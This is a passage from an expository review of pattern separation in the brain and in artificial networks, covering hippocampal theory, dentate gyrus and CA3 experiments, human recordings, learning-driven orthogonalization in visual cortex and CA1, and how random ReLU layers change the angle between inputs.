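Marr extended his ideas to the hippocampus in 1971, and Edmund Rolls and Alessandro Treves later developed them. The theory centres on CA3, an area of the hippocampus whose cells connect heavily to one another. These connections allow pattern completion, in which part of a remembered pattern reactivates the rest. If stored patterns overlap too much, a cue shared by several memories would reactivate them all. In this theory, the dentate gyrus therefore separates patterns before CA3 stores them.

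The anatomy suits this role. According to the review *Memory Disorders Related to Hippocampal Function*, about 110,000 fibres arrive from the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, in each half of a rat's brain, and only 1–2% of the dentate gyrus's granule cells are active at a time. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* (Rolls, 2017) gives totals of about a million granule cells and about 300,000 CA3 cells. Each CA3 cell receives about 12,000 connections from other CA3 cells but only about 46 from granule cells. With 1–2% of granule cells active, a CA3 cell has an average of 0.5 to 0.9 active granule inputs. Whether it receives strong input from the dentate gyrus is therefore largely a matter of chance, and two different sets of active granule cells will strongly excite largely different sets of CA3 cells.

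Many hippocampal cells in rats fire when the animal is in a particular place. In *Pattern Separation in the Dentate Gyrus and CA3 of the Hippocampus* (2007), Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues recorded such cells while rats explored a box that changed shape gradually. Very small changes altered which dentate cells fired together. When the enclosures differed more, new groups of cells became active in CA3 but not in the dentate gyrus. Leutgeb and colleagues inferred that the dentate gyrus separates patterns by changing the firing of a fixed group of cells, while CA3 switches to a different group.

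Whether the dentate result counts as pattern separation depends on the measure. If two cells fire at 4 and 1 spikes per second in one box and at 1 and 4 in the other, the same cells are active in both, but the cosine between the patterns is 8/17, or 0.47. Santoro (2013), in *Reassessing pattern separation in the dentate gyrus*, observes that the original theory was about different groups of cells being active, so these data and the theory do not confirm each other. Other studies, which identified recently active granule cells by the genes they had switched on, did find different groups for different events. It is also uncertain which cells the electrodes recorded. Leutgeb and colleagues attributed firing at several scattered places to granule cells, but later work suggested that newborn granule cells or cells in the neighbouring hilus may be responsible.

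Neunuebel and Knierim (2014), in *CA3 retrieves coherent representations from degraded input*, recorded the dentate gyrus and CA3 simultaneously while nearby and distant landmarks gave rats conflicting information. Dentate activity was severely disrupted, but CA3 cells responded coherently as a population. This is good evidence for pattern completion because it compares CA3 with one of its inputs. It is weaker evidence for pattern separation in the dentate gyrus, which would require comparing dentate activity with its input from the entorhinal cortex.

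Granule cell recordings alone cannot show whether the dentate gyrus separates patterns, because that also depends on how similar its inputs were. Suppose the granule cell patterns for two rooms have a correlation of 0.3. If the entorhinal patterns for those rooms have a correlation of 0.8, the dentate gyrus has separated them. If the entorhinal correlation is also 0.3, the dentate gyrus has left their similarity unchanged, and if the entorhinal correlation is 0.1, it has made the patterns more alike. Santoro notes that the sense organs, relay stations and sensory cortex may already have done some of the separating. Several studies had found that entorhinal patterns are on average more correlated than dentate ones, but the researchers recorded the two areas at different times, from cells that were unlikely to be connected.

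Even when a circuit's inputs and outputs are both recorded, the result depends on how the experimenter scores separation. Bird and colleagues, who showed that deleting spikes at random improves the usual scores, trace a long-running dispute about the dentate gyrus to this problem. The dentate gyrus is one of the few brain regions that keep producing neurons in adulthood. Some researchers think the new cells help by carrying more information, while others think they help by driving inhibition and making the code sparser. A score based only on low overlap is biased towards the second view.

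Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019), in *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons*, used slices of mouse brain so that they could control the input to the dentate gyrus. They stimulated the fibres entering it with sets of five pulse trains of known similarity, repeated each set ten times, and recorded the spikes of single granule cells. In all 102 recording sets, from 28 cells, the output trains were less correlated with one another than the input trains were. The correlation fell most in absolute terms for highly similar inputs, but the proportion lost did not differ significantly between input sets.

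Some of this reduction must be noise, because the outputs were less correlated than the inputs even when the input trains were identical and there was nothing to separate. Madar and colleagues analysed the variability and built a model, and concluded that simple randomness does not explain the effect. They attribute it to the way the input synapses change strength from one pulse to the next.

CA3 cells and fast-spiking inhibitory neurons in the dentate gyrus also separated the trains. At a resolution of 10 milliseconds, the CA3 cells separated them more than granule cells did, and the fast-spiking neurons separated them less. The researchers had to block some of the inhibition in the slice to make the CA3 cells fire. With 250-millisecond bins, a third type of dentate cell made some dissimilar inputs more alike. These results support Santoro's view that every brain region separates or merges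 patterns to some degree, so the useful measurement is how much each region does so.

The slice study shows that the circuit can make two spike trains less similar. The researchers recorded one or two cells at a time and delivered the same pulses to a bundle of fibres, so the study does not show whether the dentate gyrus assigns different groups of cells to two similar rooms. They did find that different granule cells tended to process the same input differently, which separation across a population would require.

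**Changing the dentate gyrus.** The closest mammalian counterpart to the fly experiment is *Dentate Gyrus NMDA Receptors Mediate Rapid Pattern Separation in the Hippocampal Network* (2007). The researchers bred mice whose granule cells lacked working NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many kinds of learning. These mice learned as well as normal mice to fear a place where they had been shocked, but they were worse at telling it from a similar place. The firing rates of their CA3 cells changed less between the two places. As in the fly, the deficit appeared only for similar cases. Unlike Lin and colleagues, the researchers changed how the cells learn, so the experiment shows that the dentate gyrus matters but doesn't test whether its sparseness does.

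In mice, researchers can also run something close to the test that Lin and colleagues wanted, by labelling the granule cells that were active during an experience and later switching them on with light. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) reviews dozens of such experiments. Reactivating the labelled cells was enough to bring back a fear memory. It could also create a false memory when the cells were in the dentate gyrus, but not when they were in CA1, the stage after CA3. The selected cells are therefore not interchangeable with the rest of the layer. Raising dentate activity improved discrimination between similar places and lowering it impaired discrimination, which fits less well with the idea that sparser is always better.

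### The dispute over the human hippocampus

The first evidence from people came from brain imaging. In 2008 Arnold Bakker and colleagues showed volunteers pictures that were new, repeated, or slight variations on earlier ones, known as lures. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, usually picks up a weaker response to a repeated picture than to a new one. In a region covering the dentate gyrus and CA3, lures evoked as strong a response as new pictures. Santoro recounts that in the entorhinal cortex, lures evoked a response like that to repeats.

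The experiment therefore compares input with output, which many animal studies did not, but it measures only blood oxygen. Each point in an fMRI image averages over a great many neurons, so a strong response does not show which of them fired. That response could come from a new group of cells, as the theory requires, or from a general reaction to something unexpected.

Amer and Davachi (2023), in *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation*, describe later studies that varied how similar the lures were. The region that includes the dentate gyrus and CA3 responded almost fully even to very similar lures, while other parts of the hippocampus did not. Sharper brain scans showed the effect in the dentate gyrus. One patient with rare damage confined to the dentate gyrus recognised old and new pictures normally but often mistook lures for pictures seen before.

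Other researchers looked at the pattern of activity across a region instead of its strength. In *Successful retrieval of competing spatial environments in humans*, Kyle, Stokes and colleagues (2015) had people recall four virtual environments. The hippocampal pattern for an environment was distinct when people remembered it well, but resembled the patterns for competing environments when people confused it with them.

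Amer and Davachi argue that frontal and parietal regions involved in cognitive control also help resolve the conflict between similar pictures, partly by changing the sensory signals that reach the hippocampus. Some of the separation measured in the hippocampus may therefore have happened earlier, which is the same problem Santoro raised. They also cite a study in which rats with dentate gyrus damage could tell similar odours apart after 15 seconds but not after 60, which suggests that the dentate gyrus is necessary at the longer delay.

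The neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga (2020), in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, argued that human hippocampal neurons do not separate patterns. His evidence came from single neurons recorded through electrodes implanted in the brains of people with severe epilepsy. Many of these neurons respond to one person or place in whatever form it appears (the "concept cells" discussed later), and also to other people and places that the patient associates with it. According to Medical Xpress' *Human intelligence just got less mysterious, neuroscientist says* (2020), he believes that the human brain does the opposite of pattern separation, and that this helps explain why human intelligence exceeds that of other animals. He also argued that separate cells for every combination of object and place would require far too many neurons. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in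 *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, reported that context did not alter the responses of such neurons. A code that kept separate events apart would be expected to vary with context.

In *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, Rolls (2021) replied that these recordings do not test the theory. CA3 needs distinct patterns when it stores a memory. After that, either the person or the place should reactivate the whole memory, so the theory predicts neurons that respond to both. A fair test would use memories formed in a single trial, but the patients often took about six trials to learn which person went with which place, and most studies of concept cells did not test memory for events. A cell that responds best to one person and more weakly to others is a normal part of a sparse distributed code.

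Rolls also answered the point about combinations. The number of memories that CA3 can store depends on how many connections each cell receives from other CA3 cells and on how sparse the code is, not on the number of possible pairings of objects and places. He cited recordings in macaques that found sparser codes in the hippocampus than in three areas of the neocortex. His reply removes the contradiction between the recordings and the theory, but it offers little direct evidence of separation in people, and the macaque comparison concerns how sparse the codes are, not how much they overlap.

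Suthana, Ekstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, replied that methods less prone to sampling bias would give a better test, and expected them to add evidence for separation. The bias could be large if human granule cells are as rarely active as those of rats. If 1% of cells were active for each picture, an electrode that could detect 50 granule cells would find, on average, one active cell for every two pictures. Recordings would therefore favor cells that respond to many related things, which are much easier to find.

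Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*, collected a far larger set of recordings, from 3,506 neurons in 97 patients during a memory test with lures. Some neurons responded differently to a familiar picture and to a lure that the patient wrongly called familiar, while the activity of other neurons matched the patient's answer. Population activity in the hippocampus predicted whether the picture really was old, and population activity in a frontal area involved in planning movements predicted the patient's decision.

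This result weakens the claim that human neurons show no sign of separation. It does not show that separation happens in the hippocampus, because the cells that distinguished lures from familiar pictures were spread across the brain. Kurilenko and colleagues describe the question as still contested. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) still describe concept cells as the building blocks of memory for events.

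### Separation by compression

Both sides of that dispute assume that separating patterns means spreading them over more cells or dimensions. In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) propose instead that people tell similar things apart by discarding what they have in common.

Suppose one dimension represents an object's shape and another its colour, and two chairs of the same shape but different colours have the patterns (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 8/10, or 0.8. Dropping the shape dimension leaves 1 and −1, with a cosine of −1, the lowest possible. But this compression also gives a chair and a lamp of the same colour identical patterns. Compression therefore works if the brain can tell which differences will matter later.

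Zhou and colleagues use the mathematics of rate–distortion theory, which finds the least information a code must keep for its errors to stay below a set limit. To apply it to pattern separation, they measure overlap as the mutual information between the patterns for two inputs, rather than their correlation. Processing two signals separately can never increase the information they share, so by this measure almost any stage that loses information counts as a pattern separator, even one that loses everything. The score that Bird and colleagues recommend uses the mutual information between a circuit's input and its output instead, so losing information lowers the score.

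The behavioural evidence covers 1,152 pairs of pictures and five existing datasets from people aged 8 to 86. Zhou and colleagues passed the pictures through artificial networks and estimated how much information would be lost in compressing one picture of a pair into the other. Pairs with greater loss were easier for people to tell apart. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that captured mainly visual features and 0.09 to 0.19 for networks that captured meaning. The link between greater loss and better individual performance held in 21 of 24 tests.

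These correlations do not favour compression over expansion as clearly as Zhou and colleagues suggest. They calculated the loss from the cosine distances between the networks' patterns, so a large loss partly means that the two pictures were less alike to begin with. Any theory predicts that less similar pictures are easier to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that other estimates of the loss partly address it. One such estimate, from networks trained to rebuild each picture from a compressed code, did not predict which pairs were easy to tell apart. Compression also had a drawback, because pictures that lost more information per unit of error led to more false recognitions, immediately and a week later.

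An fMRI study of 48 people tested the proposal more directly. People tended to perform better overall if their brain activity had a lower participation ratio, a measure of dimension, when they correctly rejected a lure than when they were fooled. The correlation was about −0.4 in the region covering the dentate gyrus and CA3, and similar in CA1 and two higher visual areas. The researchers found no region where higher dimension went with better performance. If the expansion account predicts more dimensions in fMRI patterns on successful trials, these results count against it. But the researchers measured dimension across points that each average over many neurons, and a sparse code spread over a million granule cells need not look high-dimensional at that scale.

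The fly results fit the compression account less well. Zhou and colleagues argue that too much sparseness hurts, and in their simulations forcing a code to be sparser increased both its information cost and its errors. In living flies, however, Lin and colleagues found that making the code less sparse increased the overlap between the codes for similar odours, and the flies then confused the odours. The tasks differ, since the simulated networks had to reconstruct pictures while the flies only had to tell odours apart, but the compression account is meant to explain discrimination. The mouse slices give the account some support, because CA3 has fewer cells than the dentate gyrus, yet its cells separated spike trains more strongly. Separation therefore does not require each layer to be larger than the last.

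Part of the disagreement comes from the word "expansion", which can refer to the number of cells, the dimension of their activity or the information they carry. The fly's circuit expands the number of cells about fortyfold from 50 input types. This expansion cannot add information about the odour, and the circuit's threshold discards some. The circuit then narrows to 34 output neurons. Zhou and colleagues themselves call expansion and compression complementary, and expect compression to help most when stimuli overlap heavily and vary along only a few dimensions, as the pairs of everyday objects in their study do.

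## How learning changes overlap in cortex and hippocampus

Wiring and inhibition set how much two activity patterns overlap at first, but experience can change that overlap, even in adult animals. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. Failor, Carandini and Harris (2025), in *Visual experience orthogonalizes visual cortical stimulus responses via population code transformation*, recorded populations of about 4,000 neurons in mouse V1 before and after the mice learned a task that used gratings (patterns of parallel stripes).

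The first preprint of the work, *Learning orthogonalizes visual cortical population codes* (2021), describes the task. Two gratings appeared on each trial, one on each side, and the mouse turned a small wheel to move them. It earned water by bringing a 45° grating to the centre or by moving a 90° grating away. A 68° grating was a distractor that did not indicate which way to turn. All five mice learned the task. For the recordings, the researchers showed gratings in the same apparatus but disconnected the wheel and gave no rewards. The animals' whisking and pupil responses did not differ reliably between stimuli or between recordings.

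Training changed single cells in confusing ways. Fewer cells responded most strongly to 45° or 90°, and all of that loss came from weakly tuned cells. Some cells developed lopsided tuning curves, and others developed two peaks. The population changed more simply. After training, its responses to 45° and 90° were sparser, as measured by kurtosis, than its responses to the distractor. The cosine between the 45° and 90° patterns also fell relative to the cosine between the patterns for 135° and 0°, which the task did not use.

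Training did not make the gratings easier to identify from the recordings. A linear decoder classified their orientation correctly on 799 of 800 trials before training and on all 808 trials afterwards.

### One function for every cell

Failor and colleagues explain the single-cell changes with one assumption. Each cell converts its excitatory input into a firing rate along some curve. Suppose training leaves the input alone but changes the curve, in a way that depends on the stimulus and not on the cell. A cell's old firing rate then reveals its input, and the input determines its new rate, so

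new response = g(old response)

with one function g for each orientation, shared by all cells. To test this, the researchers sorted cells into 40 groups by preferred orientation and sharpness of tuning. They fitted g as two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to a bend and one from the bend to (1, 1). For each orientation, a single function fitted all the groups. When the researchers applied these functions to the tuning curves from before training, they reproduced the lopsided and double-peaked curves they had seen afterwards.

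The fitted functions were convex (curved upwards), more so for 45° and 90° than for the distractor. A convex g reduces intermediate responses sharply and spares the strongest. Suppose g bends at (0.5, 0.2), so that a response of 0.5 drops to 0.2 while responses of 0 and 1 stay the same. Six cells respond to the 45° grating with (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and to the 90° grating with (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0). Applying g changes these patterns to (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 0, 0). The cosine between them falls from 0.33 to 0.07, and the Vinje–Gallant sparseness of each rises from 0.67 to 0.84.

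Failor and colleagues prove that sparseness cannot fall under any convex g that never decreases and has g(0) = 0. Their proof covers sparseness measures that ignore overall scale, so the old and new responses can both be rescaled to a mean of 1. In the example, the old responses become (3, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0) and the new ones about (4.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0). Since the totals match, the rescaled g must meet the line on which new equals old. A convex curve that starts at zero lies on or below that line before the meeting point and on or above it afterwards. Small responses therefore shrink and large ones grow while the total stays fixed, which makes the pattern sparser.

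But greater sparseness does not guarantee less overlap. If the same cell responded most strongly to both gratings, with patterns (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), the same g would raise the cosine from 0.80 to 0.96, because it would weaken the only responses that differ. It separates 45° from 90° because a different cell responds most strongly to each.

The convexity of the transformation also varied between presentations of the same grating. On a given trial it was similar in two random halves of the cells, so whatever drives it acts on many cells together. The suppression was strongest in the part of V1 that represents the location where the task gratings had appeared. Failor and colleagues therefore favour a fast circuit mechanism, such as local inhibition or feedback from elsewhere, triggered by familiar stimuli. In this account, learning must still change synapses in the circuit that carries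 the signal, but the excitatory inputs to the recorded cells can stay the same.

### What a perfect code can still gain

An ideal decoder gains nothing from the change because it already made almost no errors. In the published version, Failor and colleagues also modelled a suboptimal decoder with an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. This decoder improved, and they suggest that circuits downstream of V1 may resemble it.

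In *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, Bordelon and Pehlevan developed a theory that predicts the errors of such readouts after a given number of examples. The inductive bias comes partly from the overlap between patterns, which sets how far learning carries over from one input to another, as in the cerebellar models of Xie and colleagues. If a linear readout starts with all weights at zero and learns only to answer 1 to the 45° grating, changing each weight in proportion to the cell's activity, its answer to the 90° grating will be the cosine between the two patterns. For the six cells above, that is 0.33 before the transformation and 0.07 after it. A mouse that has begun to pull the 45° grating to the centre will therefore tend to pull in the 90° grating too, which in this task triggers a burst of white noise. With enough trials the readout can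 correct the error in either code, so lower overlap helps the animal mainly while it has few examples.

Failor and colleagues add that a mouse has no natural reason to care about the tilt of a grating, so treating all gratings alike is a sensible default, which orthogonal patterns may help the brain override. But they recorded only before training and after the mice had become proficient, so the data do not show whether the patterns separated early enough to help the mice learn. They also could not test whether stronger convexity led to better choices, because the mice made no choices during the recordings.

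Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex*, trained mice to respond to one orientation and hold back for another in a task that became progressively harder. A linear readout separated responses to the two stimuli more accurately in these mice than in naive mice that passively viewed the same stimuli. The trained mice had a more compact cloud of responses to each stimulus from response onset, and the two clouds moved further apart during the trial. Random expansion does not both tighten the clouds and move them apart. The comparison does not separate the effect of learning the task from the effect of seeing the stimuli many times.

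### Exposure without reward

The same ambiguity applies to the mice that Failor and colleagues trained. The researchers changed the title of their study twice, attributing the effect to "learning" in the 2021 preprint, to the link between a stimulus and a movement in a November 2022 revision (*Visuomotor association orthogonalizes visual cortical population codes*), and to "visual experience" in the 2025 article. They gave no reason for the changes in the revision notes, which list only added analyses, or in the published abstract.

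The final title makes the weakest causal claim, which suits the original experiment because no group of mice saw the gratings without learning the task. The distractor appeared about as often as the other two gratings, but the response to it changed less. This is some evidence that the task had an effect beyond that of exposure, but it doesn't rule out an effect of exposure alone.

In *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Homann, Kim and colleagues showed four mice a loop of four images for about an hour a day over six days, with no task or reward, and followed about 50 V1 cells in each mouse. Across the mice, the 25 or so most active cells responded about as strongly on the last day as on the first, while the roughly 200 less active cells responded much more weakly. Applying a convex function to the first-day responses would produce the same pattern.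 Population sparseness rose steadily, and individual cells became more selective among the four images.

The responses of different cells also became less correlated across the images. This correlation compares cells rather than images, so it does not directly measure how much the patterns for two images overlap. It may still bear on overlap, because among the most responsive cells, those that preferred different images became less correlated, while those that preferred the same image did not. Weaker responses are noisier, and noise alone can lower a correlation, so Homann and colleagues repeated the analysis on cells whose responses had grown and found the same difference.

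*Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations*, another study of mouse V1, found that the share of neurons strongly driven by one of the stimuli fell from 40.8% to 27.1% after several days of training on image sequences. However, Homann and colleagues cite a study that found stronger responses after exposure, though it measured them under anaesthesia. They think running, anaesthesia and mild shocks may explain some of the differences between experiments.

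*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of learning with and without reward. The researchers recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at once across the visual cortex while mice ran through virtual corridors with textured walls. Over about two weeks, thirsty mice learned that one texture (leaf1) led to water and another (circle1) did not. A second group, neither thirsty nor rewarded, ran through the same corridors for similar periods. A third group saw only gratings on the walls, to control for the experience of virtual reality itself.

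After training, many more neurons in a group of medial visual areas distinguished leaf1 from circle1, and the increase was similar with and without rewards. The gratings group showed no such increase. In V1, the fraction of selective neurons changed little. Reward had a clear effect only in anterior areas, where some cells became active in the rewarded corridor and fell silent once the water arrived.

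Zhong and colleagues then introduced leaf2, a different crop of the photograph used for leaf1, and never rewarded it. The thirsty mice at first licked for water in the new corridor and later stopped. The researchers drew a line in activity space from circle1 to leaf1 and measured where responses to leaf2 fell along it. In naive mice, the responses fell towards the leaf1 end. After training with leaf2, the responses moved towards the midpoint, so that the direction from the midpoint to leaf2 became orthogonal to the line.

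At that point leaf2 is as far from leaf1 as from circle1, so a readout based on the difference between leaf1 and circle1 no longer treats leaf2 as another leaf. The patterns for leaf1 and leaf2 need not be orthogonal. The shift occurred in all visual regions, most strongly in the medial areas. It also occurred in the mice that never received rewards, for which the two leaf textures had the same value.

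Reward is therefore not necessary for much of the separation in visual cortex. In behavioural experiments, Zhong and colleagues found that exposure also speeds up later learning, as expected if it prepares a useful code. These results fit the final title of Failor and colleagues' paper, but because the changes in V1 were modest, it is unclear how much of the effect in that study's mice came from exposure alone.

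### Separate states for the same sight

A function such as g can separate two patterns only if they differ. Two stretches of corridor that look identical evoke the same input and therefore the same output, so telling them apart requires memory of what came before. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues studied this in hippocampal area CA1 in *Learning produces a hippocampal cognitive map* (2023), published in final form as *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (2025).

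Researchers at Janelia followed thousands of CA1 neurons while mice learned to collect rewards on two subtly different virtual tracks. Janelia's news release, *Mapmaking in the mind*, compares the tracks to different floors of a hotel. At first the activity patterns were similar, both for the two tracks and for different places on one track. They became less correlated in stages as the mice collected rewards more efficiently, and ended up orthogonal. This happened because individual neurons came to respond in only one state of the task, meaning one particular situation within it. The researchers call these neurons "state cells".

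Sun and colleagues compared this sequence of changes with several models, and only a hidden Markov model with a clone structure reproduced it. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of observations as the product of hidden states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In the clone version, each observation has several hidden states, called clones, which can produce only that observation. Two clones of "grey wall" therefore produce the same observation but can be followed by different ones.

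In a simplified version, one track consists of cue A, grey, grey and water, and the other of cue B, grey, grey and no water. Suppose the model has a single state for grey. If the tracks are equally common, grey leads to more grey half the time, to water a quarter of the time and to no water a quarter of the time. After cue A, the model therefore gives the correct sequence of grey, grey and water a probability of 1 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. With four clones of grey, one for each position on each track, each state has only one possible successor, and the probability rises to 1.

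The model has to learn this arrangement from the sequences. It starts with random transition probabilities and calculates how likely each clone is to be the current state at each step. It then adjusts the transitions to match those estimates and repeats the process. Suppose the model estimates that one clone of grey is slightly more likely after cue A and another after cue B. The first clone then gains a stronger link to water and the second a stronger link to no water, which makes the assignment clearer in the next round.

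The probabilities of the clones serve as the model's activity pattern. For example, if the first grey stretch has two clones, both tracks might give (0.5, 0.5) before learning, with a cosine of 1. Partway through learning, one track gives (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.2, 0.8), and the cosine is 0.47. At the end, the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. The same process separates the two grey stretches within one track, because the first leads to more grey and the second to the reward zone.

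Standard sequence models did not reproduce the orthogonal codes seen in the mice. In a seminar abstract, Nelson Spruston, a senior researcher on the project, reported that long short-term memory networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, do not naturally produce such codes when trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. This is probably because a network trained only to predict can do so perfectly without orthogonal patterns, provided its readout can tell the patterns apart, just as the decoder could in V1 before training. In the clone model, by contrast, the probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence for one clone counts against the others.

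The clone model has an advantage here because its designers gave it discrete states that compete with one another, so a final code made of separate states is expected. The model also matched the intermediate stages, which is stronger evidence because its designers did not build in the order in which the patterns separated. Neither result shows that the hippocampus uses the same learning procedure.

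Learning can separate the hippocampal activity patterns that a task requires an animal to distinguish without reorganising the whole code. Chiossi, Nardin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning reshapes the hippocampal representation hierarchy*, recorded rats over several days as they learned a task in which the correct choice depended on both place and context. The code represented context, direction of movement and position in a hierarchy, and this overall arrangement persisted through learning. The representation of context changed only at the positions where the rats needed the context to choose correctly.

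### When learning makes neurons more redundant

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found that learning increased redundancy in V4, an intermediate visual area. This contrasts with the results from mouse V1, which fit a common view that learning makes sensory codes more efficient by removing redundancy. The team recorded from two monkeys trained to judge the orientation of flickering noise patterns. Each monkey learned two tasks, one contrasting 0° with 90° and the other 45° with 135°.

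A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and neurons share part of this noise. Liu and colleagues calculated the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the neurons' responses indicate the stimulus. They then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the shared noise but leaves each neuron's own responses intact. Redundancy is the Fisher information after shuffling minus the Fisher information before shuffling.

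In all four task periods, redundancy was close to zero early in training and rose as the monkeys' performance improved. On average, the redundant share of each neuron's information grew from almost none to about half. The total information in the recorded sample rose with learning in three of the four periods and showed no clear trend in the fourth.

Redundancy can rise without any loss of information when neurons share evidence. Suppose two cells receive independent noisy evidence, each worth one unit of information, for a total of two. If each cell instead responds to the average of both pieces of evidence, the noise variance halves and each cell alone carries two units. Shuffling gives a total of four, but the real total is still two because both cells now carry the same information, so half of the shuffled total is redundant. A later stage that reads only one of the cells gets twice as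 much information as before.

Liu and colleagues attribute the sharing to a form of Bayesian inference, in which sensory neurons combine input from the eyes with expectations from elsewhere in the brain. Once a monkey has learned that each trial contains one of two orientations, evidence from one part of the image or one moment is informative about the others. The theory therefore predicts that redundancy also builds up within a trial. It did so in three of the four periods, and in the fourth it rose during roughly the first half-second.

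The same neurons did not show a consistent rise in redundancy with learning when the monkeys viewed the stimuli passively later the same day. This counts against a permanent change in the wiring from the eyes and suggests that the redundancy depends on doing the task.

These findings are compatible with a fall in the overlap between average patterns, because the two measures can change independently. Suppose two cells respond on average with (3, 1) to one stimulus and (1, 3) to another, with a noise variance of 1 in each cell. The cosine between the averages is 0.6 regardless of the noise. If the noise is independent between the cells, the squared difference between the patterns, in units of noise variance, is 2² + 2², or 8. If the noise has a correlation of −0.5, it tends to raise one cell's response when it lowers the other's, as a change of stimulus does, and the value falls to 5.3. With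 a correlation of +0.5, the value rises to 16, because the noise tends to move both responses together while the stimulus moves them in opposite directions.

This also explains why the average noise correlation is a poor guide to redundancy. Liu and colleagues found that it fell in one task period, rose in another and did not change in the other two. *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models* reports that training monkeys to discriminate contrast reduced noise correlations in V4 and increased information about the stimulus, but did not clearly change the distance between average patterns. The two V4 results come from different tasks and use different measures, so the second does not show that redundancy fell.

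The trial-to-trial variation that Failor and colleagues found in V1 is also shared between cells, but it need not limit information. In the six-cell example, a change in convexity raises or lowers the responses of the second and third cells together. Those two cells respond equally to both gratings, so the fluctuation does not resemble a switch from one grating to the other. Decoding can therefore be nearly perfect even when variation is strongly shared.

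The purpose of these changes is still disputed. Homann and colleagues interpret sparser, less correlated responses as a more efficient code, while Liu and colleagues think sensory neurons learn to duplicate one another's information when the task makes that useful. Both could be right if passive exposure reduces weak responses and active inference adds shared signals. But Failor and colleagues and Homann and colleagues recorded their mice during passive viewing, when Liu and colleagues found no consistent increase in redundancy, so their results do not test Liu and colleagues' idea. A proper test would measure both overlap and redundancy in the same neurons throughout learning, during the task and during passive viewing, and would include a group that sees the stimuli without ever learning the task.

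## How artificial layers change the angle between inputs

Researchers can calculate how an artificial layer changes overlap instead of inferring it from recordings. A typical layer multiplies the incoming pattern by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each unit's total. Before training, the weights are random. In a wide layer, multiplying by random weights leaves the angle between two patterns almost unchanged, so any sizable change comes from the activation function.

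### Random ReLU layers pull patterns together

The most common activation function in the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive totals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what a very wide layer of such units does to two inputs separated by an angle θ. With Gaussian weights and no biases (constants added to each unit's total), the new angle θ′ satisfies

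cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

For orthogonal inputs, θ is π/2, so sin θ is 1, cos θ is 0, and the output cosine is 1/π, or 0.32. A quarter of the units are active for both inputs, and their contributions to the dot product are all positive, so none cancel. For inputs with a cosine of 0.8, θ is 0.64 radians and the formula gives (0.6 + 2.50 × 0.8)/π, or 0.83.

Each further layer applies the same formula to the result of the one before:

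| ReLU layers | Inputs with cosine 0 | Inputs with cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

After 20 layers, the angle between two unrelated inputs is almost the same as the angle between two closely related ones. Depth alone therefore makes patterns more alike and erases information about how similar the inputs were.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a random layer with a threshold separates patterns, because the two results use different measures. ReLU activities are never negative, so all output patterns share a positive average, which raises their cosine. Subtracting the average turns the cosine of 0.83 into a correlation of (0.827 − 0.318)/(1 − 0.318), or 0.75, which is lower than the 0.8 at the input. By this measure, the ReLU separates the patterns, but less than an on–off threshold that activates half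 the units, which lowers 0.8 to 0.59. As with random expansion, though, the next layer's output depends on the cosine.

The patterns get closer more slowly with each layer. If θ is the angle between them, the slope of the map from old to new cosine is 1 − θ/π, which equals 1 for identical inputs. At small angles, each layer reduces θ by about θ²/(3π), so after many layers the angle is roughly 3π divided by the number of layers.

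### Order and chaos

Other activation functions can push patterns apart. Joudaki and Hofmann (2024), in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, describe all of them with one formula. For an activation function scaled to keep the patterns' length constant, a wide random layer turns a cosine ρ into

κ(ρ) = c₀² + c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ² + …

The coefficients add up to 1 and depend only on the function. The constant c₀ is a unit's average activity, so c₀² is the cosine between orthogonal inputs after one layer (1/π for the ReLU). If the average is zero, the first term disappears and every nonlinear function shrinks a positive ρ, because higher powers of a number between 0 and 1 are smaller than the number itself. A nonzero average counteracts this separation by making patterns more similar.

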